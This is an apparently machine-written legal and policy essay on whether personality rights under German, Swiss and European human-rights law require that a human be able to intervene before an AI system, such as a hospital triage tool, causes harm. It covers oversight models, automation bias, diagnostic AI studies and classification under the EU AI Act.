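# Human oversight duties for AI systems: why a person must be able to intervene before personality rights are infringed

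## What personality rights and human oversight are

Personality rights are private-law rights that protect a person's body, privacy, honour, name, image and control over personal data. Human oversight is the monitoring of an AI system by people who can understand it, intervene and stop it. Both are relevant when software acts on someone without waiting for a human to agree. Prior intervention means that a human can stop or change the system's act before it affects the person concerned. Later review means that a human examines the act after it has taken effect, when the harm can only be corrected or compensated.

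A hypothetical case shows why the difference matters. A 61-year-old woman comes to a hospital emergency department with nausea, sweating and an ache in her jaw. She types her symptoms into a terminal. An AI system combines her answers with her electronic record and gives her the lowest of five priorities, which immediately changes the waiting list. Staff call patients in the order shown on the screen. Ninety minutes pass before a doctor sees her and recognises a heart attack.

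The patient is invented, but real software has made the same kind of error. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors data processing by EU institutions, gives an example in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). It cites a 2018 report by the care regulator that Babylon Health's symptom checker, which served patients of Britain's National Health Service, missed serious conditions, including heart attacks. In Germany, a planned law would make the electronic patient record the platform for initial assessment, steering and referral. A motion at the Deutscher Ärztetag (2026), the national doctors' assembly, criticised the plan for excluding many insured people. Another motion there sought to keep high-risk AI in medical devices under human oversight, according to Ärztekammer Berlin's *130. DÄT 2026 in Hannover* (2026).

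The delay harms the bodily integrity of the woman in the waiting room. Her self-determination also suffers because nobody told her that software had set the order, so she had no chance to object or go elsewhere. The system also used her health data, some of the most sensitive information about her, to reach a result that hurt her.

### Personality rights in German and Swiss law

German law derives its general right of personality from two articles of the Basic Law, the constitution. Article 1(1) protects human dignity, and Article 2(1) gives every person the right to free development of the personality, within the limits of other people's rights, the constitutional order and the moral law. No statute lists what the right contains, and the courts have defined it case by case. The Federal Constitutional Court, in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 June 1980*, held that it also protects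 people against false quotations that impair the image they have chosen to present. The same court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2019) treated protection against published statements about a person as a distinct manifestation of the right. Another is informational self-determination, which Hochschule Rhein-Waal, in *Basic Law, Article 2, para. 1*, explains as the freedom to decide on the disclosure and use of one's own data. This right covers a patient's health record.

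Constitutional rights primarily bind the state, so a patient who wants damages from a hospital relies on section 823(1) of the *German Civil Code (BGB)*. Under that section, anyone who intentionally or negligently, and unlawfully, injures another's life, body, health, freedom, property or "another right" must pay compensation. The Federal Court of Justice counts the general right of personality as "another right". Because the section lists body and health separately, Germans often use the term "personality right" narrowly. Ehmann's *Der Begriff des Allgemeinen Persönlichkeitsrechts als Grundrecht und als absolut-subjektives Recht* confines the right to the inner, mental person and excludes life, body and health. On this reading, the woman would have a claim for bodily injury and a separate personality claim about her data.

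Swiss law treats all of this as one category, and the wider meaning of "personality rights" follows the Swiss model. Under Article 28 of the Swiss Civil Code, reproduced in droit-bilingue.ch's *Against infringements*, anyone whose personality rights are unlawfully infringed may go to court against everyone who causes the infringement. The default favours the person affected, because an infringement is unlawful unless that person's consent, an overriding private or public interest, or the law justifies it.

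The Code does not list the protected interests either. Lecture slides from Universität Zürich (2021) group the cases under headings that include bodily integrity, freedom of movement, mental integrity, honour, secrecy, informational self-determination and the right to one's own image. In one teaching case, a student finds her photograph in a bank's advertising brochure. The picture is flattering and she has an account there, so the case isolates the question of who may decide about her image. According to the slides, an intrusion must also be substantial by objective standards. Losing five minutes in a queue would hardly qualify, but waiting ninety minutes with an untreated heart attack would.

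### Why treatment without valid consent infringes them

Both legal systems treat a medical intervention, even a correct and successful one, as an infringement of the patient's rights unless something justifies it. Buchner (2020), in *Informed consent in Germany*, traces the German rule to 1894, when the Reichsgericht, then the highest court, held that a treatment remains an injury even if its purpose is good and it succeeds. Only the patient's will can make the treatment lawful, even when the doctor understands the patient's interests better than the patient does. Courts now base the rule on human dignity and the right to physical integrity in Article 2(2) of the Basic Law. Since 2013, section 630d of the Civil Code has also required consent for every medical measure.

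Consent is valid only if the patient knows what it is for. *Urteil VI ZR 188/23* (2024), a judgment of the Bundesgerichtshof (Federal Court of Justice), confirmed this. The doctor need only convey a general idea of the chances and dangers, but must not play the dangers down. *Einwilligung der Patientinnen und Patienten* (2026), the legal guide of the Swiss medical academy and the Swiss doctors' association (SAMW / FMH), reaches the same result under Swiss law. It treats every medical intervention as an intrusion into personal freedom that consent ordinarily justifies. Treatment without valid consent is unlawful and can lead to damages. A patient may refuse even treatment needed to survive.

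*Informed consent in German medical law* (Buchner and Freye, 2022) describes a dispute, dating back to the 1894 judgment, over which right a doctor infringes by treating a patient without consent. The courts have consistently treated it as bodily injury. Critics, many of them doctors, object that healing a body does not injure it, and that the wrong lies in overriding the patient's freedom to decide. Both sides regard consent as indispensable, so the answer makes little difference in ordinary practice. The critics' view has some merit for automated decisions, because it locates the wrong in someone, or something, deciding in place of the person affected.

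The doctor must also inform the patient early enough for a considered choice. German courts do not accept information given so late that the patient believes they can no longer back out of a process already under way. Buchner notes that thirty minutes before the procedure is usually too late. The law of consent thus already contains a form of prior intervention, in which the patient can stop the procedure before it begins.

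Triage fits this doctrine only in part. A ranking does not touch the body, and hospitals do not normally ask patients to consent to their place in a queue. The woman's bodily claim rests on delay by a hospital that had taken her into its care. In an emergency, treatment can also be lawful without the patient's actual consent. Section 630d allows a measure that cannot wait if consent cannot be obtained in time and the measure matches the patient's presumed will. Buchner and Freye give the unconscious accident victim as the typical example. Consent therefore cannot fully protect patients in an emergency department, and much of their protection depends on the staff who can still change the order of the list.

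These rules also apply when AI is used. *Aufklärung beim Einsatz von KI-Systemen in der medizinischen Behandlung* (Thouvenin, Elger and colleagues, 2024) applies the ordinary Swiss requirements of information and consent to treatment with AI. Switzerland has no AI statute, and *KI in der Medizin* (SAMW / FMH, 2026) assumes that doctors, with their patients' agreement, still decide how to use such a system. That assumption does not hold in the triage case, because the ranking takes effect before any doctor has made a decision.

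### What Article 8 adds

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees respect for private and family life, home and correspondence. The European Court of Human Rights has interpreted "private life" broadly enough to cover most of what personality rights protect. It includes physical and mental integrity, so treating a mentally competent adult without consent interferes with private life. It also includes medical data, a person's name and image, and reputation if the attack on it is serious enough.

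The concepts differ in whom they bind. Article 8 obliges states to refrain from unjustified interference and to protect people from one another. A patient cannot bring a case against a private clinic in the Strasbourg court; she can complain only that her state failed to protect her. Article 28 of the Swiss Civil Code applies between private parties, while public law governs interventions by public authorities, according to the Zürich slides. The case of Princess Caroline of Hanover, which the slides also use for teaching, shows how the two levels connect. German courts had allowed magazines to print many photographs of her daily life. She took Germany to the Strasbourg court, which found in 2004 that the state had not adequately protected her private life against the private publishers.

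The justifications differ as well. A public authority may interfere with private life only on a legal basis and only where a democratic society needs the interference for one of the aims in Article 8(2), such as health or public safety. Under Article 28, an overriding private interest can be enough. A private clinic and a public authority that use the same triage software therefore have to defend it on different grounds.

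Newer European rules add duties that concern AI systems themselves. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. Human oversight is both a requirement for these systems and a duty of whoever uses them, as the German Medical Association points out (Bundesärztekammer, 2026). The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the handling of personal data and restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty opened for signature in 2024, commits the states that join it to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

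Under the AI Act, the provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority in a professional activity. In the triage case, a software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The overseer would have been a nurse or doctor whom the hospital had assigned to watch the system and override it if necessary, but there was no overseer that Saturday.

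### Forms of human involvement

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) defines human oversight as active involvement by at least one human operator, who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It regards oversight during operation as the most consequential kind, because the operator can still act before an output takes effect.

The usual vocabulary blurs the difference between a person who can intervene in a system's decisions and one who makes them. *Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) sets out a common list, ordered by decreasing involvement: humans in command, in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. It describes humans in the loop as people who can intervene in the system's decisions, yet its medical example is a physician who reviews suggested diagnoses and makes the decision. No diagnosis follows if that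 physician is absent, whereas a system in which a person merely can intervene carries on without them.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) bases its taxonomy on the difference between two kinds of human involvement. Involvement is constitutive when no output can take effect without it. It is corrective when the system produces its output by default and a human outside that process can prevent or change it. A scale of automation levels from 2000 treats the two as neighbouring steps. At level five the computer acts if a human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux see a break between these levels because, if the human does not respond, the computer acts only at level six.

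Baum and Laux then divide corrective involvement by time. Synchronous involvement lets the human change the decision at hand. Asynchronous involvement, such as a weekly audit, changes only how the system behaves in future. Anticipatory involvement sets limits beforehand and revises them with experience. Baum and Laux count a check as synchronous if it comes before the decisions take effect, even if a hospital holds back a batch of decisions overnight and releases them after the check. Their criterion matches the distinction between prior intervention and later review.

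| Form of involvement | If the human does nothing | In the emergency department | Prior intervention for this patient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each act (constitutive) | The ranking has no effect | A nurse confirms each priority before the list changes | Yes |
| Watching with a veto (corrective, synchronous) | The ranking takes effect | A doctor follows incoming rankings and can change them | Yes, if the doctor acts before the delay does harm |
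| Review afterwards (corrective, asynchronous) | The ranking stands | A team audits last week's rankings and adjusts the system | No |
| Limits set in advance (corrective, anticipatory) | The ranking takes effect within the limits | The hospital bars the lowest priority for possible heart symptoms | No, though the limit may prevent the error |

One system can combine several of these forms of oversight. A hospital might require a doctor to sign off on every discharge but let the system rank new arrivals unless someone intervenes. A patient who is told that this hospital "has a human in the loop" learns very little without knowing which decision that refers to.

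Baum and Laux also conclude that approving every output does not by itself make a person an overseer. They use the term for someone who is systematically prepared and able to monitor the system consciously and intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. Someone who clicks "approve" without looking still meets the definition of a gate but protects nobody, and a well-prepared doctor with a veto may protect patients better. One nurse can both approve outputs and oversee the system, but she then has to check a process she is part of, and Baum and Laux warn that she can lose the necessary distance.

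An overseer can also lose distance from the system gradually. For example, a clinician may supervise an early-warning system in intensive care, with the power to override its triage priorities. After long use, the system's predictions have shaped the clinician's own sense of what a dangerous course of illness looks like. The clinician can still override the system, but the independent judgement that would prompt an override has weakened.

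A related and better-known weakness is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and even experienced radiologists were affected. The EDPS advises deployers to treat a system as autonomous, and to organise oversight accordingly, when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. In the emergency department, a confirmation step would have given the nurse a chance to stop the ranking, but it would not have helped the woman with the aching jaw if the nurse had looked at her and still trusted the ranking.

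## Why the human must be able to act before the harm, and what speaks against it

A nurse who trusts a wrong ranking does not help the patient, but a hospital in which nobody can change the ranking in time has ruled that help out from the start. The case for prior intervention runs as follows:

1. Some infringements of personality rights are irreversible.
2. Compensation does not restore the right.
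3. Only a person can weigh the individual case and answer for the decision.
4. Therefore a person must be able to act first.

Irreversibility and the limits of compensation explain why someone must intervene early, but not why it must be a human, since a second program or a fixed limit could also stop a dangerous ranking. Premise 3 requires a human, but a complaints officer who weighs the case a month later would satisfy it. The conclusion therefore needs all three premises. It also depends on an unstated assumption that humans who can intervene will do so well often enough to matter, and several of the objections below are directed at this assumption.

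### Irreversible harm and the limits of compensation

Premise 1 is easy to confirm in some cases. Heart muscle that has died for lack of blood does not grow back. A clinic that mistakenly sends a patient's diagnosis to her employer can apologise and ask the employer to delete the message, but the employer still knows the diagnosis. Other infringements, such as a misspelt name in a record, do little lasting harm if someone corrects them promptly. Because the premise covers only "some" infringements, the conclusion cannot cover every act of every AI system.

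Many cases lie in between, and whether the harm can be undone depends on what other people do in the meantime. Ulgen's *AI and the Crisis of the Self* describes the algorithms that set students' grades when the Covid-19 pandemic prevented exams. Norway's data protection authority asked the International Baccalaureate Organisation to correct grades that the authority considered unfairly processed. Changing a grade in a database takes seconds, but getting back a university place that has gone to another applicant is much harder.

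The triage case works the same way. For the first few minutes the wrong priority is only an entry on a screen, and a nurse can change it with no harm done. The harm grows while the woman waits. For her, acting "before" means acting while a change in the list still helps, which may be some time after the system produces its output. There is no such interval when an intimate photograph appears on a public website, because the first visitor may copy it.

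Premise 2 concerns what the law can do once that interval has passed. As a starting point, Section 249 of the German Civil Code requires whoever owes damages to put the injured person in the position they would have been in without the harmful event. Where restoration is impossible, as with dead heart muscle or a leaked diagnosis, the law awards money, which can only be a substitute.

However, the law routinely accepts such substitutes. Cars kill people, and states respond with licences, speed limits and compulsory insurance, but they do not require a second person in every car who can brake for the driver. Compensation is imperfect, which is a reason to prevent harm, but this does not show that prevention is justified however great the burden.

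A better defence of premise 2 uses a distinction from Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). Under a property rule, nobody may take what belongs to a person without that person's consent. Under a liability rule, anyone may take it if they afterwards pay a price set by a court. Medical consent works like a property rule, so a surgeon may not operate without consent and compensate the patient later. If later review were the only protection against an AI system, a hospital could in effect infringe patients' rights as long as it paid the court's price. Patients would then have a weaker kind of right than before, however generous the payments. This reasoning fits treatment and the use of data better than triage, where consent plays little part.

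### Injunctions against threatened infringements

German and Swiss private law both let a person go to court before an infringement happens. In Germany, section 1004 of the Civil Code allows a property owner to demand the removal of an interference and to seek an injunction if there is reason to fear further interference. The section mentions only ownership, but the courts apply it by analogy to the interests that section 823(1) protects, including health and the general right of personality. Otherwise, the only remedy for infringing these interests would be damages.

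Unlike in a claim for damages, the claimant does not have to prove fault. There must be a threat of an unlawful infringement, and after a first infringement the courts presume that another may follow. If none has occurred yet, the claimant must point to concrete facts showing that one is imminent, and general unease about a hospital's software would not be enough.

Under Article 28a of the Swiss Civil Code, a person can ask the court to prohibit a threatened infringement, to end an existing one, or to declare a past one unlawful if it continues to have a disturbing effect. They can also still claim damages. A full trial takes far too long to stop an imminent infringement, so interim measures often matter more in practice. Article 261 of the Swiss Civil Procedure Code allows them if the applicant credibly shows an actual or expected infringement that threatens harm that is "not easily reparable".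 This is close to a statutory version of premise 1, and it makes irreversibility a reason to act early on incomplete evidence.

### When a remedy must suspend the measure

The European Court of Human Rights has developed a similar idea for state measures. Article 13 of the Convention guarantees an effective remedy before a national authority to anyone with an arguable claim that their Convention rights have been violated, and a remedy that comes after an irreversible measure may not be effective.

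*Čonka v. Belgium* (2002) concerned a Slovak Roma family whose asylum claims Belgium had refused. In August 1999 they asked the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, to review and suspend the order against them. In October Belgium flew them to Slovakia. The European Court of Human Rights held that an effective remedy must be able to prevent measures that violate the Convention and have potentially irreversible effects, and that states may not carry out such measures before a national authority has examined them. Belgium argued that its officials in practice waited for the outcome of urgent applications. The Court rejected this argument because Article 13 requires a guarantee, and a practical arrangement does not provide one.

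The other leading judgment is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of De Souza Ribeiro v. France* (2012). It concerned a Brazilian man who had grown up in French Guiana, where his family lived. Police stopped him at a road check in January 2007, and he could not show a residence permit. The next day he applied to a court for review of his removal, and France deported him less than an hour later. A French court afterwards found the removal order unlawful.

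The Grand Chamber ruled in his favour, but on narrower grounds than he had argued. According to the summary in *De Souza Ribeiro v France*, he wanted every challenge based on Article 8 to suspend removal automatically. The judges reserved automatic suspension for graver claims, such as a risk to life or of torture. For Article 8 claims, they required a real opportunity to challenge the removal and a sufficiently thorough examination by an independent and impartial body. France had removed him too quickly to allow either.

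Because most personality rights fall under Article 8, the case law supports only the rule that the state must not act so quickly that a challenge becomes pointless. It does not show that the state must always wait for a decision before taking an action that could infringe these rights.

In an earlier ruling in the same case, in 2011, the majority of a smaller Chamber found no violation, partly because the removal had turned out to have no irreversible effects. Dissenting judges, whose opinion Lexploria reproduces, objected that this judged the situation with hindsight. They also saw no logical reason to limit suspension to the gravest rights, since sudden separation from one's family can do lasting damage too. The objection about hindsight also applies to triage. Nobody can tell at 2 p.m. which low-priority patient will turn out to have had a heart attack, so a hospital has to decide by type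 of act and possible harm, before it knows which errors will prove serious.

### From courts to overseers

All these doctrines concern courts and remedies, giving the person affected a claim that an independent judge decides. None of them requires a hospital to have a nurse oversee a triage system. *Čonka* and *De Souza Ribeiro* did not involve AI, and in EU law the requirement of human review before adverse measures comes from other sources.

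Extending this argument to AI oversight takes a further step, because an injunction only helps people who can see the harm coming and have time to reach a court. The woman in the waiting room does not know that software has ranked her, and even if she did, she would not get a hearing within ninety minutes. Anyone who sets up a process that acts too quickly or too invisibly for the people affected to defend themselves should therefore build in a way for someone to stop the harm on their behalf. German tort law has a similar general principle that anyone who creates a source of danger must take reasonable precautions to protect others from it.

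This argument relies on an analogy that has gaps. Unlike a judge, an overseer works for the hospital, may never speak to the patient and usually gives no reasons. Overseers therefore cannot replace access to a court. The duty to take precautions also does not specify which ones, so an automatic rule that sends every patient with possible heart symptoms to a doctor might satisfy it. The Strasbourg court's insistence on a guarantee carries over best. If nurses merely happen to glance at the list most evenings, the hospital has a practical arrangement but not a guarantee.

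### Whether only a person can weigh and answer

The demand for a human has to come from premise 3, which says that a machine cannot properly weigh an individual case and cannot answer for the result. Philosophers and lawyers have defended both claims in several ways, and their arguments do not all lead to the same kind of oversight.

Ulgen starts from Kant's view that human dignity rests on the capacity for reason and that people must never be treated simply as a means. Ulgen concludes that law and policy on AI must recognise people as agents who can reason, judge and choose, and that interaction with the technology must not diminish those capacities. On this view, an algorithm that grades a student from averages is wrong because it reduces the individual to a statistic. This explains why the triage patient may feel wronged even by a correct ranking. It is less clear that an overseer puts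 this right. A nurse who silently corrects the list from a back office helps the patient medically but gives her no more say than the software did. Respecting the patient as an agent requires telling her what is happening and listening to her answer.

A second argument for human oversight is that machines lack abilities that judgement requires. *Mensch und Maschine* (2023), an opinion by the Deutscher Ethikrat, Germany's national ethics council, concludes that technology cannot replace human judgement. It lists eight abilities that practical reason requires, including weighing conflicting values, empathy and justifying one's own moral judgements. The conclusion rests partly on the systems available at the time, which in the council's view lacked an understanding of meaning and any reference to a reality outside language. AI models have improved enormously since March 2023, so an argument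 for oversight that depends on what machines cannot yet do may not hold for the next model.

In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), Reuben Binns gives a reason that depends less on the state of the technology. The reason is individual justice, the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases. A system that predicts from past data must generalise, however accurate it is, so individual justice has to come from human judgement.

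The obvious difficulty is that people generalise too. Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that even judgements that seem individual rest on generalisations. A triage nurse who sees a grey, sweating face and calls a doctor is relying on the faces of earlier patients. But unlike the terminal in this example, which has only the typed answers and the electronic record, she can notice something nobody thought to ask about. This supports a second look by someone who is not confined to the system's inputs. It does not quite establish that only a human could provide one, since a hospital could give the software a camera.

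In medicine, another argument comes from the conversation between doctor and patient. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, take from the medical ethicist Edmund Pellegrino three questions that a doctor must answer in turn: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. AI can help a great deal with the first two. The third depends on what the patient values and fears, which the doctor learns by talking to her. Some patients would accept a risky operation for a chance of walking again, while others with the same scan would refuse it. Omeljančiuk and colleagues conclude that doctors have a duty to consult a tool that has proven accurate, but no duty to let its output replace their judgement.

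Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, limit the doctor's discretion. A patient may decide unreasonably because the decision concerns her own life, but a doctor has discretion only as a means to the patient's health and wishes, and it may shrink if some other means serves them better. Where AI support demonstrably leads to better decisions, doctors have no right to ignore it, though they may depart from a recommendation if they have reasons to think it wrong for the individual. Professional pride therefore does not justify a veto. The dialogue argument also hardly applies to triage, where the ranking comes before any conversation and usually determines how soon one can begin.

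The claim about answering for the result goes back to Andreas Matthias's *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). It is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. Matthias argued that when machines learn, the manufacturer and the operator can no longer predict what they will do in every situation. Society must then either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face harms for which nobody is justly responsible.

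Appointing an overseer closes this gap only if the overseer has the knowledge and control that Matthias described; otherwise the hospital has only found someone to blame. Omeljančiuk and colleagues adopt the term "responsibility choreography" for situations in which clinicians remain fully accountable but have lost the power to decide. They also consider the objection that hospital teams have always shared responsibility. They answer that members of an ordinary team can explain their own contributions and challenge each other's, but when a team relies on an opaque system, nobody can reconstruct a central part of the decision.

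In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for the control that responsibility requires. The first, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts in its environment. The second is that the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for its effects. Neither condition requires anyone to watch the system while it runs. A designer who has foreseen the situation, built in the right response and accepted responsibility could in principle satisfy both.

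Premise 3 is therefore too strong. A person or an institution must answer for what the system does, but that does not require a person to supervise it while it runs. Whether people judge individual cases better than machines depends on the task and on what each can observe. The argument still supports letting a human intervene before harm occurs when the possible harm is serious and hard to reverse, the people affected cannot protect themselves in time, and a human has information or authority that the system lacks. The triage case meets all three conditions, while an automated appointment reminder meets none.

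### Huq's alternative: a well-calibrated machine

Aziz Huq, an American legal scholar, disputes that people have a general right to a human decision. *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) considers several possible grounds for such a right against public bodies: accuracy across the population, the interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the individual quality of the decision, and harm to third parties. Huq finds that none of them justifies a general right. Human officials also make mistakes, rely on crude categories and give reasons that do not reflect how they decided. Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court, as the usual answer to concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination.

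Much of this is persuasive, and a defence of oversight cannot rest on comparing a flawed machine with an ideal doctor. But a duty to make prior intervention possible is narrower than the right Huq rejects, because the software may still make the decision as long as somebody can stop it.

Statistical calibration is also not enough on its own. A risk score is calibrated if, for example, about two in a hundred of the patients it gives a two per cent risk of a heart attack have one. The score would then be accurate for the group, but those two patients would still go to the back of the queue. A person who can see that one of them is getting worse has a reason to intervene even if the score has no defect. Huq's objection is stronger where the person has no such extra information. If a clerk has exactly the same information as the software, a right to the clerk's opinion may add only the clerk's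 errors.

### Green's charge that oversight legitimises bad tools

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although there is little evidence of this. People often fail to recognise when an algorithm is wrong, and they override it at the wrong times. Green's more serious objection is that requiring oversight makes a flawed tool look acceptable, so an agency can buy it, put an official next to it and blame the official when something goes wrong. An ineffective safeguard may therefore cause harm, because the agency might otherwise have rejected the tool.

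Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, extend the complaint to advertising and everyday language. They compare the phrase "human in the loop" to environmental claims that make a polluting product look clean. They think a decision system is probably a case of humanwashing if the human in it has no evident effect on the outcome, and they advise readers to ask for evidence of what the human changes.

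Defenders of human oversight have to accept the evidence. If overseers in a given hospital do not catch errors, their presence does not justify using the system, and the hospital must find another safeguard or do without the software. Green proposes an earlier check. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the choice and show with empirical evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would have to review and approve that justification.

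Agency approval is compatible with human intervention before harm and in one respect more thorough, since it can stop a bad tool before it ranks any patients. However, it cannot deal with cases that nobody foresaw when the agency approved the tool. Both checks are therefore worth having, but approval should come first because human oversight is a poor remedy for software that should never have been bought.

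### The harm done by waiting

Human intervention takes time, and delay can itself infringe personality rights. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock within seconds. If a cardiologist had to approve each shock, the patient would die before the approval came. When someone uploads an intimate picture of a former partner, an automatic filter can block it at once. If a human had to review every block first, the picture would stay online in the meantime, exposing the person in it.

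In these examples, the person whom prior intervention is meant to protect is better off if the machine acts immediately. Therefore, "a person must be able to act first" cannot mean that the machine must always wait for approval. The law of consent makes a similar exception for emergencies.

Prior control can take other forms in such cases. The defibrillator patient consented to the implant, and a cardiologist chose the settings before the device fired. The filter can block the picture provisionally and leave the final decision to a person, because restoring a wrongly blocked photograph is easier than recalling a published one. The general principle is to compare the harm of acting wrongly with the harm of waiting, and to choose the less harmful option until a person can review the case.

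Triage is difficult because patients can be harmed whether the software's rankings wait for confirmation or take effect at once. If the hospital holds back every ranking until a nurse confirms it, patients may wait unsorted during the busiest hours, including those the software would have correctly sent to the front. If the rankings take effect at once, the woman with the heart attack drops to the bottom. One answer is to let the software move patients up immediately but require a nurse's confirmation to move anyone down. But each patient who moves up still pushes others back.

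### Systems that outperform doctors

The hardest objection is that even if a human can intervene in time, there may be no reason to want this if the machine is better. The most striking figures are in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), published on 22 October together with a paper in *Science*. It reports on the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which coordinates a simulated panel of medical experts. In a test that imitated a diagnostic work-up, MAI-DxO had to choose questions and tests, revise its hypotheses as results came in, and decide when to commit to a diagnosis.

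MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General physicians correctly diagnosed 36 per cent with textbooks and online references, and 22 per cent without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the system's work-ups also cost less than the doctors'.

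In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) criticised an earlier version of the study because its 21 physicians, who scored 20 per cent, had worked without textbooks or colleagues. The 2026 version addresses part of this criticism by giving physicians access to references, which raised their score by 14 percentage points but still left them far behind the AI.

A separate study in *Science* from April 2026 used real records. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston found that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). In one emergency case, the model correctly suspected that a patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, explained the symptoms. At triage, it was right in 67 per cent of cases, against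 50 to 55 per cent for two experienced physicians, according to allenlimd's *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*. By admission, when both the model and the physicians had more information, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The AI's advantage was clearest at the stage where the woman in the waiting room came to harm, which makes it difficult to argue for keeping AI out of triage.

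Simulated cases nevertheless leave much open. The file contains findings that somebody has already collected, whereas a frightened patient at a terminal may forget a symptom or describe it badly. Cases that a leading journal prints as diagnostic puzzles have unusual answers, so they cannot show how often the system would raise a false alarm over ordinary heartburn. The physicians worked alone, without the specialists a hospital would call in. A correct diagnosis is only one step towards the right treatment, and the study did not measure whether patients would fare better. The April study has a similar limit, since it tested blinded second opinions and not decisions in real time, as Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey notes in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*.

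The overall scores don't show whether the doctors and MAI-DxO err on the same cases, and for oversight this is the most important omission. MAI-DxO missed roughly 52 of the 304 hard cases. If doctors tend to recognise those 52, a veto would be valuable even though the doctors are much worse overall. But if the system also solves every case in the doctors' 36 per cent, the doctors have nothing to add on these puzzles.

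Research on joint decisions by humans and AI gives some reason for pessimism. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, which found that humans and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses appeared in decision tasks and where the AI alone did better than the humans. Where the humans alone did better than the AI, the combination outperformed both.

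A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that a system is right for 80 of 100 patients, as MAI-DxO was on the emergency cases. An overseer catches and corrects half of the 20 errors (a detection rate of 50 per cent) but wrongly changes 5 per cent of the 80 correct outputs (the false override rate). That gives 80 + 10 − 4 = 86 correct decisions, six more than the system achieved alone. With a false override rate of 15 per cent, the overseer wrongly changes 12 correct outputs and the total falls to 78. At this level of accuracy, the overseer improves the total only if the detection rate is more than four times the false override rate. For a system that is right 95 per cent of the time, it must be more than 19 times as high.

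Oversight therefore remains useful as machines improve, but careless oversight becomes more harmful. The overseer should intervene less often and for better reasons, such as a visible change in the patient or a fact that the system did not have. Errors also differ in severity. Seeing ten patients with indigestion too early may be acceptable if it means finding one heart attack, so a hospital should count the harm that the overseer prevents and causes as well as the number of correct decisions. A veto that slightly lowers average accuracy can still be justified if it prevents the few errors that are irreversible.

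Microsoft's next study, with Beth Israel Deaconess, will test MAI-DxO on patients in emergency department waiting rooms, but has no announced start date, according to EconoTimes. Researchers will compare the system's assessments with those doctors make independently, which should show whose assessments are more accurate with real patients. To find out whether a doctor should be able to overrule the system, researchers would also have to show doctors its assessments and record what the doctors change.

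## Establishing what the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, even those that make fewer mistakes than a hospital's doctors. Its oversight rules do not apply to other systems, however often they err. To find out what the Act requires, a hospital has to establish whether its system is high-risk, who the provider and deployer are, what each must do, and when those duties begin.

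The EU AI Act's requirements differ for three tools that a hospital or ambulance service might use: software that reads prostate scans, software that ranks emergency calls, and a general chatbot that a doctor consults. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed some of these requirements with effect from 27 July 2026.

### Is the system high-risk?

Article 6 sets out two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which went out for consultation in May, explain both. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

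Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and if that law requires a third party to assess the product. A system is also high-risk under Article 6(2) if its provider intends it for one of the uses in Annex III, which cover areas such as biometrics, employment, policing and access to essential services.

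The scan reader falls under Article 6(1). Software that a manufacturer intends for diagnosis is a medical device under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. A notified body, an independent organisation authorised to check products, must assess any device in class IIa or above. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) explains that this requirement automatically makes the AI system high-risk. The paper places its own example, a system that reads prostate MRI scans, in class III. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that certain class I devices, which manufacturers may certify themselves, can fall outside the high-risk category.

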